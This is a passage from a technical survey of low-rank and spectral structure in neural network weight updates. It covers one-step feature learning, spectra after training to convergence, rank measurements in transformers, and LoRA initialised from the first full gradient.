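On data stretched along one direction, the step can give an outright advantage. Suppose the inputs have extra variance γ along that direction, whose cosine with the target direction is ρ, and the label noise has variance 1. For γ = 10 and n = 0.2d, their Theorem 4.5 guarantees an advantage when ρ is between about 0.36 and 0.69. This condition is only sufficient, so there may also be an advantage outside this range. There is no advantage if the stretched direction is perpendicular to the target direction.

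### A nonlinear feature from one step on a middle layer

The directions in a deep linear network are still linear functions of the input. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) showed in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* that a single direction can represent a nonlinear function of the input if a nonlinear layer comes before it.

Their network has two hidden layers. The first keeps its random weights and maps an input x to a vector of random features h(x). The middle weight matrix starts at zero and is trained for one gradient step. The training procedure then draws random biases for the middle ReLU neurons and fits the output weights on new data.

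Because the middle matrix starts at zero, every middle neuron receives zero from every sample, so all the slopes are equal. (The slope of ReLU at exactly zero is a convention, and it must not be 0 here.) The output is also zero, so the residuals equal the labels. The step is therefore the output weights times the average of yᵢh(xᵢ), with no remainder. On a new input x, every middle neuron then receives a multiple of the same number,

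(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ ⟨h(xᵢ), h(x)⟩.

This is an average of the training labels, with each label weighted by how similar the random features of its input are to those of x. With enough samples, it becomes a smoothed version of the target. The smoothing shrinks linear functions of x by a factor of about d and quadratic ones by about d², and learning a linear feature takes about d samples and a quadratic one about d². The new biases then let the output layer fit a nonlinear function of the feature.

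For a target g(xᵀAx), where A is a matrix and g is a polynomial, the learned feature is close to xᵀAx. About d² samples are enough, whatever the degree of g, if the first activation has no constant or linear part. For d = 1,000 and a quadratic g, that is a million samples, while a kernel method needs about d⁴ = 10¹². When A has full rank, the target depends on all d directions, so the first layer of a two-layer network has no small subspace to find and the network gets no comparable reduction in samples. Nichani and colleagues also construct a target, ReLU(xᵀAx) for a suitable A, that their network learns with a number of samples polynomial in d. A two-layer network can approximate this target only if its width or weights grow faster than any polynomial in d.

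According to Moniri and Hassani, a 2024 paper by Wang, Nichani and Lee uses the same design, with a random first layer and one gradient step on the second. The low rank is exact partly because of this design. If the middle matrix started at random values, the slopes would vary and the change would again include a remainder beyond the low-rank part.

### Two-layer networks trained to convergence

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained both layers and continued until the network fitted its data, which removed the theory's two most artificial restrictions. The network had d = 1,000 inputs and N = 1,500 tanh neurons, and they trained it on n = 2,000 samples. The target was a smoothed ReLU of one projection plus a small multiple of the input's squared length. They used the tangent-kernel scaling, so dividing their learning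 rates by d converts them to the scale used here.

| Optimizer | Learning rate in the paper | Converted rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, full batch | 5 | 0.005 | 0.364 | Bulk unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.369 | Bulk unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.022 | 0.238 | Bulk and one spike |
| Adam | 0.092 | not comparable | 0.211 | Heavy tail |
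| Kernel method, for comparison | – | – | 0.319 | – |

In the run with one spike, the leading singular vector of W lined up with the target direction. A learning rate of 0.022 is far too small for a single step to produce a visible spike, so the spike must have built up over many steps.

But training longer does not make up for a small learning rate. Wang, Engel and colleagues trained the same network at different learning rates, each time until the training loss fell below 0.00001. Below a threshold rate, the largest singular value stayed at the edge of the bulk and its direction was barely aligned with the target. Above the threshold, it left the bulk and the alignment grew with the rate, much as in the one-step theory.

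Theorem 5.2 of Wang, Engel and colleagues helps explain why no spike appears at small learning rates. It shows that when full-batch gradient descent trains the first layer of a sufficiently wide network, the loss falls exponentially and the total distance that W travels is bounded. On the scale used here, this distance is of order 1 in Frobenius norm, which is too small to change the bulk in the limit but large enough to allow a spike. As they note, the theorem does not rule one out.

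Adam gave the lowest error and a different, heavy-tailed spectrum. In a heavy tail, many singular values move out of the bulk and thin out gradually, so it is unclear how many directions to count. The tail contained useful directions in a test where the target depended on five directions. The top 100 singular directions of W came much closer to those five with Adam than with gradient descent.

A heavy tail does not by itself show that a network predicts well. When Wang, Engel and colleagues drew the initial weights from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are very large, the trained network had a heavy tail but a test error of 1.48, which is worse than predicting a constant.

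Martin and Mahoney (2021) described a similar progression in larger networks. They sorted weight spectra into "5+1" phases that correspond to different strengths of regularization, of which the "bulk plus spikes" phase resembles the two-layer theory. Many of the best pretrained models had heavy tails instead. Wang, Engel and colleagues regard a heavy tail as the extreme case of a bulk with spikes, which would make the one-spike spectrum an early or mild form of what long training produces. Their experiment with BERT, a pretrained language model, shows that the size of an eigenvalue and the alignment of its eigenvector need not change together. As they fine-tuned BERT on the sentiment of tweets, the leading eigenvalue of its feature kernel first fell and then rose, while the alignment of the eigenvector with the labels grew.

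### Rank measurements in transformers

The evidence from transformers, the architecture of current language models, depends heavily on the measure of rank. Several studies report the stable rank of the weights, which falls when a spike grows. In the earlier example with d = 1,000 and N = 2,000, W₀ has a stable rank of 343. Doubling its largest singular value, with the others unchanged, lowers the stable rank to about 87.

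*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the stable rank of attention weights drops sharply early in language pretraining and then levels off. The drop depends on the optimizer and the data. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), the stable rank of a small language model trained on Shakespeare collapsed under AdamW, a variant of Adam, but held steady under Muon. On a small image model, AdamW caused no collapse and outperformed Muon. These measurements are consistent with a growing leading direction, but they are only indirect evidence for it, because they concern the weights rather than the change in the weights, and several growing directions would also lower the stable rank.

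In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters and measured the change in weights between consecutive checkpoints, for example between steps 1,000 and 2,000. They compared ordinary training with five methods that force some part of training to have low rank. The changes from ordinary training had the largest relative gap between the first and second singular values. This is close to the operator-norm claim because the gap measures how far one direction stands out. But each change combines many steps, and there was only one training run for each method and size.

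The same study offers a rough test of how much of the gradient matters. GaLore, one of the five methods, keeps only a low-rank part of each gradient, of rank 256 for the largest model. Its final perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 19.87, compared with 19.43 for ordinary training. So a few hundred directions per step are nearly enough, but GaLore imposes the low rank, and 256 directions are many more than one.

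*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) finds that gradients inside transformer blocks typically have a large nuclear rank, which is the squared ratio of the sum of the singular values to the Frobenius norm. The nuclear rank gives much more weight to small singular values than the stable rank does. The two-layer gradient G from the earlier example has a stable rank of only about 1.4, but by a rough estimate its nuclear rank is above 200, because the thousand small singular values of the remainder add up. A large nuclear rank is therefore evidence that a gradient has more than a negligible part outside its leading direction, but it does not rule out a dominant direction.

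The two-layer theory predicts the singular values of the weight change over the first few steps of training from scratch, but none of these studies records them.

### The first gradient as a starting point for fine-tuning

The first gradient has a practical use in fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a new task. The standard way to fine-tune with little compute and memory is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps a pretrained matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices P and Q. The adapted matrix is W + PQ, where the change PQ has rank at most r, for example 8. P starts at small random values and Q at zero.

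Because Q is zero, the first step leaves P unchanged and sets Q to a multiple of PᵀG, where G is now the first gradient of full fine-tuning. The rows of Q are then linear combinations of the rows of G. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, proved for a linear model that Q never leaves the span of the leading right singular vectors of G. If P starts small enough, it aligns with the left singular vectors in a number of steps that grows like log d. They therefore initialize P and Q from the singular vectors of G.

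The calculation behind β̂ explains why one gradient can be enough. If the new task needs the weights W + Δ and the labels have no noise, the linear model's first gradient is (XᵀX/n)Δ. If the data are also spread evenly in all directions and there are many samples, XᵀX/n is close to the identity, so G is close to Δ. The low rank of G comes from Zhang, Liu and Chen's assumption that Δ has low rank.

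They tested the method on T5-base, a language model, with tasks that require a judgement about one or two sentences. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | No fine-tuning | One full gradient step | LoRA, rank 8 | Start from the first gradient, rank 8 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 59.0 | 73.0 | 72.8 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| MRPC | 63.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| QNLI | 49.3 | 69.1 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
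| SST-2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 94.8 |

On CoLA and MRPC, a single gradient step did as well as a complete LoRA run. On QNLI it closed less than half the gap to full fine-tuning, and on a fifth task, MNLI, accuracy after one step was zero. The method in the fifth column also rescales the gradients during training, but without this rescaling it still reached 80.8 per cent on CoLA and 87.5 on MRPC, so most of the gain on those two tasks comes from the starting point.

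Harder tasks needed more directions. With the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, raising the rank from 8 to 128 increased accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53.8 to 58.1 per cent, close to the 59.4 per cent reached by full fine-tuning. On a programming test, accuracy rose from 21.0 to 26.8 per cent, compared with 35.3 per cent for full fine-tuning.

Zhang, Liu and Chen also plotted the 32 largest singular values of the weight changes after full fine-tuning of T5-base on SST-2. These values fall steeply, so a few directions dominate in operator norm, even though full fine-tuning does not force the changes to be low-rank. The plot omits the remaining singular values, so it does not show how much of the total squared change lies outside the leading directions.

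Low rank can also be only an assumption of the analysis. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) analyzes a fine-tuning procedure that replaces each gradient with its best rank-one approximation. The results describe what such updates can achieve and do not test whether real gradients have this form.

### Whether the first steps matter for long training

The theorems in the earlier sections cover only a few steps with a frozen second layer, so they may not tell us much about a network that trains for weeks. Bhandarkar and Hanin acknowledge that their analysis omits later training, and they leave open whether the early features predict later behaviour. Moniri and Hassani call the one-step model fundamentally limited. In experiments by Wang, Engel and colleagues, the most accurate network had a heavy-tailed spectrum instead of a few spikes, which adds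 to the doubt.

Moniri and Hassani defend training one layer at a time by saying that it is common in modern optimization practice, citing work by Zhang, Moniri and colleagues on optimizers such as KFAC. Those optimizers compute a separate correction for each layer but still update all the layers at every step, so this does not justify freezing one layer while training another.

The spike does not depend on freezing the other layers. Bhandarkar and Hanin update every layer at once and still get a rank-one step in each. Wang, Engel and colleagues trained both layers of a two-layer network to convergence and found a spike along the target direction when the learning rate was large enough.

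Low rank can also persist well beyond the first steps, under certain conditions. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) presents a theorem that when deep linear networks learn a low-rank target, the weight updates stay within one low-dimensional subspace throughout training. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) found similar behaviour in simulations of four-layer networks with the smooth activations ELU and GELU, where the updates to the first three layers stayed concentrated in small subspaces. These networks started from favourable initial weights, which were orthogonal matrices scaled down to a tenth, and trained by full-batch gradient descent on synthetic data. Neither result covers Adam or random initial weights of ordinary size.

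The fine-tuning results are the most direct evidence that the first gradient matters later in training. On MRPC, runs initialized from that gradient's leading singular vectors finished 18 percentage points above ordinary LoRA, although both had the same rank and could in principle reach the same weights. But a pretrained model already has good features, so its first gradient on a new task is probably more informative than that of a random network. The same experiment on a transformer trained from scratch would be a much harder test.
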